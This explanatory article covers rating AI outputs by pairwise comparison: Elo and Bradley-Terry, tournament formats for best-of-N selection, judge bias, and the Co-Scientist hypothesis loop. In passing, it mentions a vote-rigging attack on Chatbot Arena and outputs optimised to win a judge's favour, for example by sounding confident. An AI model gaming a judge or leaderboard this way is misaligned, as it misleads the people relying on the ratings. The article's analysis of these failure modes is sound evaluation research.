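# Optimising AI outputs against head-to-head ratings, and how such ratings are exploited

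## How head-to-head comparisons become a rating

Optimising AI outputs against head-to-head ratings means producing several answers to one task, having a judge compare them two at a time, turning the verdicts into a numerical rating for each answer, and building on the highest-rated answers. Each answer, called a candidate, may be an essay, a scientific hypothesis, a program or a prompt (the instructions a user gives to a model). The judge is a person or a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The method for calculating the ratings comes from chess, and public leaderboards also use it to rank AI models.

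*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, has a public page that shows a visitor two texts for the same scenario without revealing which model wrote which. The visitor picks the sloppier text or marks both. If the visitor picks one, the model that wrote the other wins, and its rating rises while the loser's falls. If both models had started at 1000 points, the winner would move to 1016 and the loser to 984. Each of the benchmark's 18 models has 142 to 181 such games, and the models are ranked by rating from cleanest to sloppiest.

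### Why people compare in pairs

A computer can check a sum or run a program against tests, but a cover letter or research plan has no answer key, and many different answers may be good. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give this lack of a gold standard as the reason evaluation of open-ended tasks has moved towards preferences.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) prefers pairwise comparisons to fixed scales because judges apply the scales inconsistently and the scales drift. An output that gets seven out of ten on Monday may get a six on Friday. Comparing pairs is also easier for the judge because it breaks one hard judgment into many small ones, as *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) points out.

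The number of comparisons needed to cover every pair grows quickly, reaching 190 for twenty candidates. Judges can still be biased when they compare pairs, so the emotional-intelligence study had to swap the order of the answers and handicap long ones. Each verdict also only ranks one answer above another, so the winner may still be a bad answer.

### The Elo update

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the best-known way of turning wins and losses into a number. Each competitor i has a rating Rᵢ. Before a match against j, the two ratings give an expected score for i:

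E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

This is the predicted chance that i wins. After the match, the rating of i changes to

R′ = R + K(S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually ½ for a draw, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. The change depends on how surprising the result was.

Suppose a candidate rated 1000 meets one rated 1100, with K = 32. The lower-rated candidate's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20.5 points, and rises to 1020.5, while the favourite loses the same amount and drops to 1079.5. If the favourite wins, it gains only 11.5 points and the other candidate loses 11.5. If the favourite wins 64% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out on average (0.64 × 11.5 ≈ 0.36 × 20.5), and the gap tends to stay near 100.

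A rating gap therefore corresponds to a win chance. A 15-point lead means about 52%, and it would take around 2,000 matches between the two to distinguish that from luck with the usual 95% confidence. A 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests treating candidates less than 50 points apart as practically tied. That is sensible for small tournaments, but a 50-point lead still means a 57% win chance, which is a real edge if there are enough matches to support it.

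The choice of K can have a large effect on ratings. In chess it is commonly 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses a common set-up, starting every item at 1000 with K = 32. With that K, a single match between two equally rated candidates leaves them 32 points apart, more than twice the 15-point lead above. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which has people compare spoken dialogue systems, sets K at 4 so that one noisy verdict changes the ratings only slightly. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, recommend a small K for closely matched models and a larger one where one side is clearly better, but this requires knowing roughly how close the models are before choosing K.

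### Order of play, and fitting the whole record at once

When ratings are updated after each match, recent matches weigh more, so the order of results affects the final ratings. Suppose candidates A and B start with equal ratings and play ten matches against each other, winning five each. If A wins the first five and B the last five, then with K = 32 B finishes 50 points ahead. If the order is reversed, A finishes 50 points ahead. In the first case, A's first win is against an equally rated opponent and the next four are against a lower-rated one, so A gains fewer points from each win than from the one before. B then starts its run as the lower-rated candidate, so it gains more in total from its five wins.

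Boubdir and colleagues measured how much the order of matches affects ratings. They simulated 1,000 results between two models, reshuffled them repeatedly, and recalculated the ratings each time from a start of 1400. When one model won at least 60% of matches, the ratings held steady. When the models were nearly even, a single ordering often failed to separate them or ranked the wrong one higher. This is a problem for anyone optimising outputs, because the candidates still in contention late in the process tend to be close to one another. Averaging over at least 100 orderings fixed most of the problem.

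The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, removes the problem at the root. It gives each competitor one strength β and sets the chance that i beats j at

P = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, but we calculate the strengths from the complete record instead of adjusting two numbers after each match. We find the strengths that make the record most probable. If Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, this means maximising the sum of Wᵢⱼ × ln P over all pairs. The order of the wins doesn't matter because the sum uses only their counts. In the ten-match example, both candidates get the same strength.

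With only two competitors, the fitted gap in strength is the natural log of one's wins divided by the other's. If A beats B in 64 of 100 matches, the gap is ln(64/36), about 0.575. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, converts that to about 100 Elo points. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, makes this conversion and centres its ratings on 1500.

Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, rates AI models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. It began with match-by-match Elo, found the ratings too variable, and tried averaging over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. In December 2023 it announced a switch to Bradley–Terry. Match-by-match updates suit chess because they favour recent games, which matters when players improve or decline, and because no central office has to recalculate every rating. Arena had every vote in one place,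 and its models mostly stayed the same, as Bradley–Terry assumes. That assumption suits a written answer even better, since a text does not change between matches. Match-by-match updates are useful for a model in the middle of training because they follow its changes, although LMArena notes that the ratings never settle.

Under Bradley–Terry, a candidate that has won every match has no finite strength, because a higher number would always fit the record a little better. This happens often in small tournaments, and the usual remedy is a penalty on extreme values. A candidate's rating can also change because of matches it did not play. Suppose A has beaten B three times out of four, B has beaten C three times out of four, and A and C have never met. With the average fixed at 1000, A is rated 1191, B 1000 and C 809. If C then wins one more match against B, A's rating falls to 1151. Min, Pang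 and colleagues (2025) base a method of attack on this property in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*.

### A rating belongs to its pool

Both methods determine only the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every rating leaves the predicted win chances unchanged. The competitors whose results determine a set of ratings form a rating pool, and a rating has meaning only within its pool. A rating of 1662 in DiagnosticIQ therefore can't be usefully compared with a rating of 1201 on Arena.

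Because these ratings depend only on how candidates fare against each other, they can mislead someone improving outputs in rounds. If eight candidates all improve, or all get worse, so evenly that the win rates among them don't change, their ratings don't change either. A top score can also rise just because weaker candidates have entered and the leader has beaten them. Keeping some old candidates in the pool helps, provided the judge compares them with new ones.

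Codeforces, a programming contest site, rates its human participants with a many-player version of Elo. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) placed AI models among the human entrants of past contests and calculated the rating implied by each model's finishing position. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 contests and 948 in Division 4. The opponents alone cannot explain the whole 1,122-point gap, because the divisions also have different problems and the test used only two contests from each. Still, reporting either rating without naming the division would badly mislead readers.

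Arena had a milder case in 2023, when it separated the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found the March version at 1201 and the June version at 1152. Users may have preferred the March version, but the two had also faced different opponents, because LMArena had retired the March version before several newer models arrived. The voters and their questions may have changed as well. To test whether users preferred the March version, LMArena put it back and collected votes on the two head to head.

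### When strength does not fit on one line

Elo and Bradley–Terry both assume that strength can be measured on a single scale, so if A is 147 points above B and B is 147 above C, A must be 294 above C. A 147-point lead corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 84% of the time.

Now suppose that C beats A 70% of the time instead, making a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. This can easily happen with texts. A might be more accurate than B, B better organised than C, and C so much livelier than A that the judge overlooks accuracy. No three ratings can reproduce these win rates. If every pair meets equally often, each candidate wins half its matches, so the fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match.

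An uneven schedule does more harm. If A and B meet 100 times, B and C 100 times, and A and C only 10 times, with the same win rates as before, the fitted ratings put A 109 points above B and 218 above C.

| Match | Actual win rate | Prediction, equal schedule | Prediction, few A–C matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| B against C | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| A against C | 30% | 50% | 78% |

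Because of how the matches were scheduled, A looks like the clear winner of the group in the ranking, even though it loses seven out of ten matches to the candidate in last place.

Language-model judges do give such cyclic verdicts. Xu and colleagues had two OpenAI models judge answers from three AI systems at a time and counted the instructions on which the verdicts formed a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the share was about 4% when the three systems differed widely in quality and 8% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21 to 23% in both cases. Once the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 systems they ranked. Both judges are old, and the difference between them suggests that a stronger judge will contradict itself less. Rewording the judge's prompt seems to help little. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier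 work tried six prompt templates with limited improvement.

The averaging mainly helps people who run leaderboards, because they pool thousands of questions. The cycles appear within individual questions, so someone choosing among eight answers to one question can still run into them, and those answers are usually close in quality.

A single rating scale can mislead even without a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, construct a group of three in which the first player beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and the second almost always beats the third. If, for example, the first wins 55% of its matches against each opponent and the second wins 95% against the third, then over 100 matches per pair the first collects 110 wins and the second 140. An Elo fit puts the second about 77 points ahead of the first, even though the second loses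 most of their matches. A candidate in a tournament can therefore rate higher by beating weak opponents heavily than by narrowly beating everyone. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers instead of one, which handles this case.

### Optimising against the number

Once every candidate has a rating, the ratings can be used to improve outputs in three ways. The simplest is selection, which means producing a batch and keeping only the highest-rated candidate. Rewriting makes new candidates out of the winners. In *Tournament of Prompts*, Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) do this by having language models debate which of two prompts gave the better response. Another step combines the strong parts of both into a new prompt, which enters the next round at 1000 points. Training changes the model itself, so that it produces the winning kind of answer more often from the start.

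All three raise the rating in the hope of raising quality. In an ordinary batch of candidates, higher-rated work is usually better, since better work tends to win. But a rating also includes error, from luck and whatever else sways the judge, so choosing the highest-rated candidate selects for error as well as quality. If the two vary independently across candidates, each along a bell curve of the same width, selection still improves quality, but on average by only half of the winner's rating lead over the average candidate. The other half of the lead is error.

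Rewriting and training can do worse, because they change the candidates themselves. If a confident tone wins matches, the next round of candidates will sound more confident, whether or not the content has improved. Errors that used to be scattered across the batch now push the candidates in one direction. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working once people aim at it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this risk on Arena, where developers can fit their models to the leaderboard.

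Competing for a top rating can make models narrower even when the judge is never wrong. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated a leaderboard on which each model had a level of competence in each of several skills, each question called for a mixture of them, and the better answer always won. Each round added a new model built to take the top Elo rating. Over 32 runs, the models grew narrower, improving at whichever skills the starting questions happened to favour. The rating reflects performance on the average question, so the fastest way to raise it is to get better at the most common kind. The narrowing got worse when the simulation also added new questions, chosen for how sharply they separated the models. When the researchers replaced Elo with a rating that gives no extra weight to repeated questions, the models kept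 a broader mix of skills. The simulation is highly simplified, and real developers have reasons besides a leaderboard to build a good model.

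## Picking the best of several outputs by tournament

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N candidates for one task and a judge picks one to keep. The result can't be better than the best candidate, but the possible gain is still large. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 13 percentage points higher if it gets five attempts and any success counts, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 21 points higher. A judge that picked a successful attempt whenever there was one would achieve the whole gain.

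The judge could also score each candidate separately. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) tried both approaches on eight candidates per problem, with the same judging criteria. On problems from the American maths competition AIME, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 78% right when the judge approved or rejected each candidate alone, and 83% when the judge compared them in pairs. But comparison can't make up for a judge's lack of context. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader that had plenty of context and scored each proof alone beat both pairwise tournaments it was tested against.

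### Three formats and what they cost

In a knockout, the candidates form random pairs, the judge picks a winner from each, and the winners form new pairs until one is left. If the number in a round is odd, one candidate goes through without playing. Every match removes one candidate, so N candidates need only N − 1 matches, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate.

A round-robin compares every candidate with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 matches for N candidates, and picks the one with the most wins or the highest rating. A wrong verdict takes away only one win from the best candidate. All the matches can run at once, whereas each round of a knockout can start only after the previous round ends.

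The remaining format keeps a running score or Elo rating for each candidate and uses it to choose the next pairings, usually between candidates with similar records. The simplest version is the Swiss tournament, which *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for searching mathematical documents, uses to rank 150 documents. Pairings in the first round are random. In later rounds, the program shuffles documents with equal win counts. Starting from the lowest-scoring document, it then pairs each one with the document closest in win count, skipping any it has already been compared with.

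| Format | Matches for N candidates | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Round-robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 496 |
| Chosen pairings, six matches each | 3N | 24 | 96 |

Judging only selected pairs instead of every pair saves few comparisons with eight candidates but many with 32. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks attempts at programming tasks, uses a round-robin for fewer than five candidates and a Swiss schedule for larger groups.

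### Eight candidates and a judge that is right 75% of the time

Suppose a judge picks the better of any two candidates 75% of the time, with independent errors. In a knockout among eight candidates, the best one has to win three matches, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.75³, or about 0.42. The tournament takes seven calls to the judge and is more than three times as likely to find the best candidate as picking at random, but it still picks the wrong one more often than not.

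If the judge votes five times on each match and the majority decides, the better candidate wins the match about 90% of the time. The best candidate's chance of winning the tournament rises to about 0.72.

| Votes per match | Calls | Match goes the right way | Best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 75% | 42% |
| 3 | 21 | 84% | 60% |
| 5 | 35 | 90% | 72% |
| 9 | 63 | 95% | 86% |

A round-robin with one vote per match takes 28 calls. If the other seven candidates are equally good, so that matches between them are coin tosses, the best candidate wins the tournament about 54% of the time. The knockout with three votes per match picks the best candidate more often and uses fewer calls. When errors are random, repeating a few matches is a good use of calls.

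### Repeated votes and shared bias

That calculation assumes the judge's errors are independent. A judge that is right 75% of the time might instead get the same quarter of matches wrong every time, perhaps because it favours longer outputs over better ones. Five votes on the same match would then always agree, so the judge would still be right in 75% of matches, and the best candidate's chance of winning the tournament would stay at 42% despite five times as many judgements.

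Some real judges come close to this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation between repeated votes at 0.94 to 0.97 for small Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for stronger MiniMax models. Under its formula, if a judge is right 75% of the time, taking five votes with a correlation of 0.95 leaves its accuracy at 75%, and a correlation of 0.68 raises it only to about 76%. With that accuracy, the best of our eight candidates would win 43% of the time instead of 72%.

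Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Buvanesh and colleagues separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Take a pair with one right and one wrong candidate, and let p be the chance that the scoring procedure puts the wrong one on top. Then

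p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. If p is 1, the procedure makes the same mistake every time and all the error is bias. If p is 0.5, the order changes from run to run and half the error is variance. Averaging more votes pushes p towards 0 for some pairs and towards 1 for others, which removes the variance but leaves the pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong.

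Their experiments show this. Two small models each wrote 128 candidates per problem in maths, code and puzzles, and each judged its own work. With more computing, variance kept falling, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers estimate that bias accounts for 91 to 99% of the error as computing grows. On average, selection accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below what a perfect judge would have reached. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks, levelled off about nine points short.

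Having a judge vote on several different criteria helps more than having it repeat the same general vote. Guan and Du compared one general vote per match, five general votes, and five votes that each applied a different criterion, such as logical soundness. For GPT-5.2 on AIME, the results were 67%, 69% and 83%, respectively. The smaller GPT-5-mini was the judge in all three cases, so the large gain came from the variety of criteria.

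### The knockout theorem

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout can become almost perfectly reliable if two conditions hold for the problem at hand. The model must have some chance p_gen of writing a right answer, however small. The judge must also have a chance p_comp above one half of picking the right answer from any pair of one right and one wrong. With N candidates and K independent votes per match,

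P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses in one of its log₂ N rounds. The first term shrinks exponentially as N grows, and the second shrinks exponentially as K grows, so we can make the chance of failure as small as we like. The tournament uses at most (K + 1) × N calls, including those that generate the candidates.

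The bound is very loose. Suppose half the model's answers are right and the judge is right 75% of the time. With eight candidates, the formula gives 34 votes per match to keep the failure rate below 5%, but five are enough.

We can see why by following the share of right answers from round to round. Let p now be that share and q the chance that a match between a right and a wrong answer goes the right way. The winner of a match is right if both candidates were right, or if one was and the judge picked it, so the share in the next round is

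p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With one vote per match, a 75% judge raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 63%, 74% and then 84% over three rounds. With 64 candidates, and so six rounds, the final answer is right 97% of the time. Adding candidates is therefore enough even with K fixed, although the failure rate then falls only as a power of N. In this example, each doubling of N roughly halves the failure rate once it is small.

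If the judge is worse than chance on a problem, the theorem gives no guarantee, and by the same equation each round lowers the share of right answers. With q at 40%, that share falls from 50% to 35% after three rounds (eight candidates) and to 23% after six (64 candidates). Extra votes make this worse. With five votes per match, the majority picks the right answer over a wrong one only 32% of the time, and a tournament of eight candidates then yields a right answer 24% of the time, compared with 50% for picking a candidate at random.

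Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with four votes per match. Accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. It stayed far below 100% because the conditions fail on many questions, for instance when the judge doesn't know enough to tell the answers apart. On the questions where an earlier run had suggested that the judge beat chance and the model was sometimes right, accuracy in fresh runs rose from 55% to 80%.

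They also propose a league version, which picks the candidate with the highest average win rate against random opponents. It can still pick the right answer when the judge is consistently wrong about one pair. Suppose the right answer A wins only 40% of its matches against B, but wins 90% against C, a much more common wrong answer, while B beats C only half the time. A still has the highest average. But like an Elo rating, an average win rate can favour a wrong answer that beats weak opponents very reliably. On GPQA the two formats performed about equally well. With 16 candidates, matching each against four or five opponents was nearly as accurate as a full round-robin.

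### Reward Reasoning Models

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains a judge for such comparisons. The judge reads a question and exactly two answers, writes out its reasoning and names a winner, with no ties allowed. In training it earns +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 otherwise. To choose among more than two answers, the researchers ran either a knockout tournament or a round-robin, and converted the round-robin results to Elo ratings. In either format, a majority of several votes from the judge can decide each match.

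The knockout was tested on sets of 32 candidates for general-knowledge, maths and science questions. The larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, picked a right answer 77.4% of the time on average with one vote per match and 79.7% with five. That 2.3-point gain required 155 calls per set instead of 31. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 56.0% on the same candidates. On the science questions, the smaller judge went from 49.2% to 49.0% with the extra votes.

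A separate test on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared the formats with eight candidates per problem. A perfect judge would have scored 91.7%, and choosing the most common answer scored 86.8%.

| Larger judge on MATH | One vote per match | Eight votes per match |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Elo | 90.3% | 90.5% |

A plain knockout got within two points of a perfect judge in seven calls. A full round-robin with eight votes per match took 224 calls and scored half a point higher. Differences this small don't show that either format is better, but they suggest starting with the knockout.

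### Choosing the pairings

Elo with chosen pairings makes sense when there are too many candidates for a round-robin and one wrong verdict shouldn't decide the result. *AutoSG* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose between programs that solve design problems that need lengthy simulation. Testing one program on an antenna design can take 75 hours of simulation, so a language model compares the code instead. Each pool has 11 programs, one original and ten revisions, all starting at 1500 points.

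The schedule has two phases. In the first, the system repeatedly matches the two programs that have played least between them, until each has at least three matches. In the second, it continues until each has at least six, giving priority to the pair with the highest value of

1000 / (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + 1) + 10 × (6 − (mᵢ + mⱼ)/2)

where R is a program's rating and m its number of matches so far. The first part favours close ratings and the other favours programs that have played little. Two programs with equal ratings get 1000 points from the first part, but a gap of 32 rating points cuts that to about 30, which is also what two programs with three matches each get from the other part. In practice, then, the system looks for very close pairs first and evens out the number of matches when there are none.

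The system also skips a match if the ratings are more than 400 points apart and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This rule can hardly ever apply, because after six matches each interval still reaches about 500 points either side, so two programs would have to be about 1,000 points apart. Instead, the system saves matches by stopping at about six per program, which used 35 of the 55 possible pairs (64%). Over nine runs, the chosen program ranked at or near the top of its pool when the researchers executed the programs to check.

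Evidence is mixed on whether pairing candidates with similar scores works better than pairing them at random. *$V_1$* (2026) reports better results with similar pairs. Buvanesh and colleagues found that the same method ranked candidates less consistently than random pairing, probably because close pairs are harder to judge, although it had lower bias on coding problems. Their own method scores random groups of four together. It beat the better of $V_1$ and scoring each candidate separately by two to seven points on maths and puzzles, and roughly tied on code.

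### Practical choices

The order in which a judge sees two outputs can change many of its verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick a winner from each pair of summaries. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the steadiest judge and 53% for the least steady. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds this bias mostly on close pairs, which are common late in a tournament. Some judges are much less affected. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a lean towards one position of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for the small Qwen 3 8B.

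Randomising the order requires no extra calls and stops position from favouring any particular candidate. Many systems instead run each comparison in both orders and pick a winner at random if the verdicts disagree, but this is right exactly as often as a single call in a random order. The second call helps only if disagreements are settled in a better way than at random, such as by another vote or, in a round-robin, by giving each candidate half a win.

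Ties need a rule that favours neither side. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) takes four votes per match and gives a 2–2 tie to the candidate listed second. If each vote were independent and correct 75% of the time, the better candidate would win 95% of the time when listed second but only 74% when listed first. Breaking ties with a coin toss would make this 84% in either position, the same as with three votes. Chen and colleagues also use four votes, so that they can show each order twice. Guan and Du let the judge declare no preference, since forcing a choice between two equally good or equally bad answers adds noise.

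A random draw seems to be enough for seeding a knockout. Guan and Du redrew their brackets five times per problem and found little change, because most problems had several correct candidates and one unlucky draw did not eliminate them all.

The number of votes per match can vary by round. Late rounds have fewer matches, so extra votes there add fewer calls. In the eight-candidate example, using three votes per match in the first round, five in the semi-finals and nine in the final takes 31 calls and gives the best candidate a 72% chance of winning. Using five votes in every match gives the same chance but takes 35 calls. Ending each five-vote match as soon as one side has three votes cuts those 35 calls to about 26 on average, without changing any result.

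A knockout can also grow while time allows. Chen and colleagues suggest running one with four candidates, then another with four new ones, and comparing the two winners, which is equivalent to a single knockout with eight. Extra votes are of little use once repeated runs keep choosing the same candidate, because any remaining error is then mostly bias. Before going further, it is worth checking the judge's accuracy on problems with known answers, because every extra round does harm if the judge is right less than 50% of the time.

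## Writing new candidates from the winners

A tournament only selects among existing candidates, whereas a generate-and-compare loop also writes new ones from the winners. Most loops also keep the judge's reasons and use them to write the next batch.

Writing variations on a winner can improve quality more than drawing a larger batch. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the judge is never wrong. The best of 16 candidates is then on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.4 above. If we write eight variations on the best of eight, and they vary around it as widely as the first eight varied around the mean, the best variation is on average 2.8 above the mean, also with 16 candidates in total. This assumes that a variation is on average as good as its original, which is optimistic because rewriting can easily spoil a good text.

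### How Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist is a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses. The preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, February 2025) described it, and the peer-reviewed account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, May 2026), appeared in *Nature*. Both papers describe a system built on Gemini 2.0.

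A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, such as using only approved drugs. The system turns this into criteria like novelty and feasibility. Several "agents", which are copies of the same model with different instructions, then work in parallel. One searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates among experts. Another reviews them quickly without searching the literature and discards those that are plainly flawed or already known. It then reviews the rest more fully, this time with a literature search. It also breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately.

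Each new hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. Because matches take a lot of computing, the system prioritises new and top-rated hypotheses, and it is more likely to pair similar hypotheses. For a match between top-rated hypotheses, the model simulates a scientific debate over several turns before naming a winner. It compares lower-rated hypotheses in a single turn.

Pairing similar hypotheses helps find the best version of an idea, but it makes ratings harder to compare across ideas. Suppose half the hypotheses concern one protein and half another, and nearly all matches are within each half. Elo only moves points between opponents, so both halves keep an average near 1200, and the leader of each might reach 1350 even if one half is much better. The priority for top-rated hypotheses should reduce this problem by making the leaders of different groups more likely to meet.

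The next agent writes new hypotheses from the top-rated ones. It may combine the best parts of several, simplify one to make it easier to test, use the literature to fill a gap in the reasoning, or move away from a group of existing ideas. Each new hypothesis joins the tournament alongside the originals and never replaces them, so a bad rewrite wastes some matches but the better version stays in the tournament.

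Another agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises the patterns in why hypotheses win and lose. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round, which can change their behaviour without training. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for a drug to treat the nerve disease ALS. If 90% of reviews mention that a drug may not reach the brain, the summary can ensure that reviewers check for this in every later review. The agent that writes hypotheses uses the summary selectively, to avoid fitting its ideas too closely to the reviewers' complaints.

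A supervising agent tracks how well new ideas and rewrites are doing and divides the computing between them. Scientists can intervene at any time by changing the goal, writing reviews or adding their own hypotheses.

### What the rising ratings show

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten slices by when the system produced them, and recorded the highest rating in each slice and the average of its top ten ratings. Both figures, averaged over all the goals, rose from the earliest slice to the latest.

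Early and late hypotheses for the same goal compete in one rating pool, so the rise in ratings means the later ones tend to do better against shared competition. But the same model writes, reviews and judges the hypotheses, and the reasons for its verdicts go back into the prompts. The later hypotheses may do better because they are better science, because they have features this model favours, or both. The paper notes that the system does not optimise the rating directly. The rating is still at least an indirect target, since the system uses it to choose which hypotheses to build on. Both papers caution that the rating is "not based on independent ground truth".

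The researchers then examined 15 difficult goals set by seven biomedical experts. Each goal had its own tournament, which included the expert's best guess and answers from five other models, among them OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist's answers were eventually rated well above all of these, and their ratings showed no sign of levelling off. When Co-Scientist started from the experts' guesses instead of its own ideas, the ratings eventually rose even higher.

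These tournaments used Co-Scientist's own judge. Co-Scientist had revised its hypotheses over many rounds in response to that judge's criticism, while the experts' guesses and the other models' answers had no such revision, so the test probably favoured Co-Scientist. The 2025 preprint warns that the rating may favour traits that do not match scientists' preferences, quality or accuracy. It also notes that two of the newer models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive with far less computing.

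Rankings by outside judges give some support. The researchers asked four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, to rank Co-Scientist's answers against those of three rivals. All four put Co-Scientist first on average in the *Nature* version, which used 15 goals, as did three of them in the preprint, which used 11. So the preference is not limited to one judge, although language models share many of their errors, as the panel of nine judges showed.

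### Checks against known answers

In the 2025 preprint, Gottweis and colleagues tested whether higher-rated answers are more often right. They gave Co-Scientist questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, treating each question as a research goal. They then sorted all the answers into 50-point rating bands and calculated the share that were correct in each. Accuracy tended to rise with the rating, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time.

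Easy questions could produce this pattern by themselves if their answers got higher ratings. So the researchers had plain Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times and used its success rate as a measure of difficulty. For each band, they could then compare Co-Scientist's accuracy with Gemini's on the same mix of questions. This is a sensible control, but we can't tell from the 78.4% figure how much the rating contributed. We would need to compare it with the accuracy of picking a random answer, or the most common one, from the same runs.

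The *Nature* paper tests the parts of the system separately. On GPQA, rewriting raised precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 70.9% to 75.4%. This is better evidence for the loop than any of the rating curves, because the answer key doesn't depend on the judge. The model's own quality score for a set of research hypotheses also rose, from 4.7 to 5.6.

The summaries of wins and losses had less effect. Gottweis and colleagues measured the probability that reviews score a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the summaries, this probability rose from 0.521 to 0.597 on a dataset the researchers had built, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA Diamond.

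The reviewer gave a set of already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. Novelty is one of the tournament's criteria, so without search the loop could have spent its rounds improving ideas that were already published.

### Blind ranking by experts

For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had set them also ranked four answers from best to worst without knowing which system wrote each. One answer came from Co-Scientist and the others from two Gemini models and o1. Co-Scientist had the best average rank (2.36) and the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

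If the experts had ranked the answers at random, each system's expected average rank would be 2.5. Over 11 goals, Co-Scientist's average was 0.14 better than that. Chance alone would typically move a system's average by about 0.34 in either direction, so this difference could easily be luck. The other three systems must have averaged about 2.55 between them, which means the experts saw little difference overall.

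Gottweis and colleagues write that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. But the experts' scores for the systems are too close to confirm that order or rule it out. A clear lead in the system's own ratings came with, at most, a small lead among experts. The researchers call the evaluation small and say that firm conclusions need further studies.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments are a much harder test, because a persuasive argument for a drug doesn't change how the drug affects cells. The researchers tested three sets of proposals in the laboratory, each chosen by experts from the system's ranked lists.

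| Proposals | How experts chose | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, some with earlier evidence | Oncologists picked 5 from the top 30 | 3 of 5 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | Experts picked 3 top candidates | 1 of 3 |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Experts picked 3 top candidates | 2 of 3 |

In the first set, the oncologists looked for drugs that act on several disease processes at once and have a plausible mechanism against leukaemia. One of the successes, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial in patients with advanced leukaemia, and Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment.

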